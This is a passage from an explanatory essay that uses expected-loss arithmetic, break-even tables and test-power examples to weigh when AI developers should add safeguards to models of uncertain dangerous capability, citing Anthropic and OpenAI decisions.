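If k is 20, adding the safeguard has the lower expected loss whenever p is above 1/21, or about 5%. When p is 12%, the expected loss is 2.4 without the safeguard and 0.88 with it. At 50%, the losses are 10 and 0.5. Adding the safeguard is better across this whole range, so the analyst doesn't need to settle how many failed attempts went unpublished.

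| Cost of wrongly omitting ÷ cost of needlessly adding | Adding pays above | Best choice at 12% | Best choice at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.8% | Add | Add |
| 10 | 9.1% | Add | Add |
| 3 | 25% | Omit | Add |
| 0.5 | 67% | Omit | Omit |

This calculation assumes that the safeguard works perfectly. If it prevents only half the harm, the break-even point at a ratio of 20 rises to 1/11, or about 9%, and adding the safeguard is still right across the range. If it prevents only a quarter, the break-even point is about 17%, and the range is no longer enough to decide whether to add it.

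Companies have sometimes added safeguards to models they judged to be below a threshold, or not clearly above it. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the scarce experts needed to develop a new biological weapon, but restricted its help with sensitive biology anyway. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the same choice. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High risk in biology without definitive evidence that it was. But it concluded that GPT-5 did not reach the High threshold in hacking, although it had called its hacking scores probable lower bounds. That may have been reasonable if the scores were far enough below the threshold or the cost ratio was lower. OpenAI gave neither a probability nor a ratio, so outsiders can't check whether either was true.

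With a cost ratio of 3, the break-even point is 25%, which falls within the invented range of 12% to 50%. An analyst whose estimate is 12% should therefore omit the safeguard, while one whose estimate is 50% should add it. They would disagree at any cost ratio between 1 and about 7.3. More evidence about past models might narrow the range, but testing the new model again is usually more direct.

The quality of new tests matters more than their number. If an analyst starts with a 50% estimate that a model has an ability, and each test has a 30% chance of revealing that ability if it is real, it would take four independent failures to bring the estimate below 25%. A single failure on a test with an 80% chance of revealing it would bring the estimate down to 17%.

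The developer can also add the safeguard during this testing and remove it later if the results are reassuring. Anthropic did something similar with Opus 5.5's cybersecurity protections, setting a "temporarily wider safety margin" while it worked to make them block fewer harmless requests. A temporary safeguard costs less than a permanent one, which raises the cost ratio. If a few months of protection cost a third as much as permanent protection and the harm from omitting it stays the same, a ratio of 3 becomes 9, and adding the safeguard is right even at 12%.
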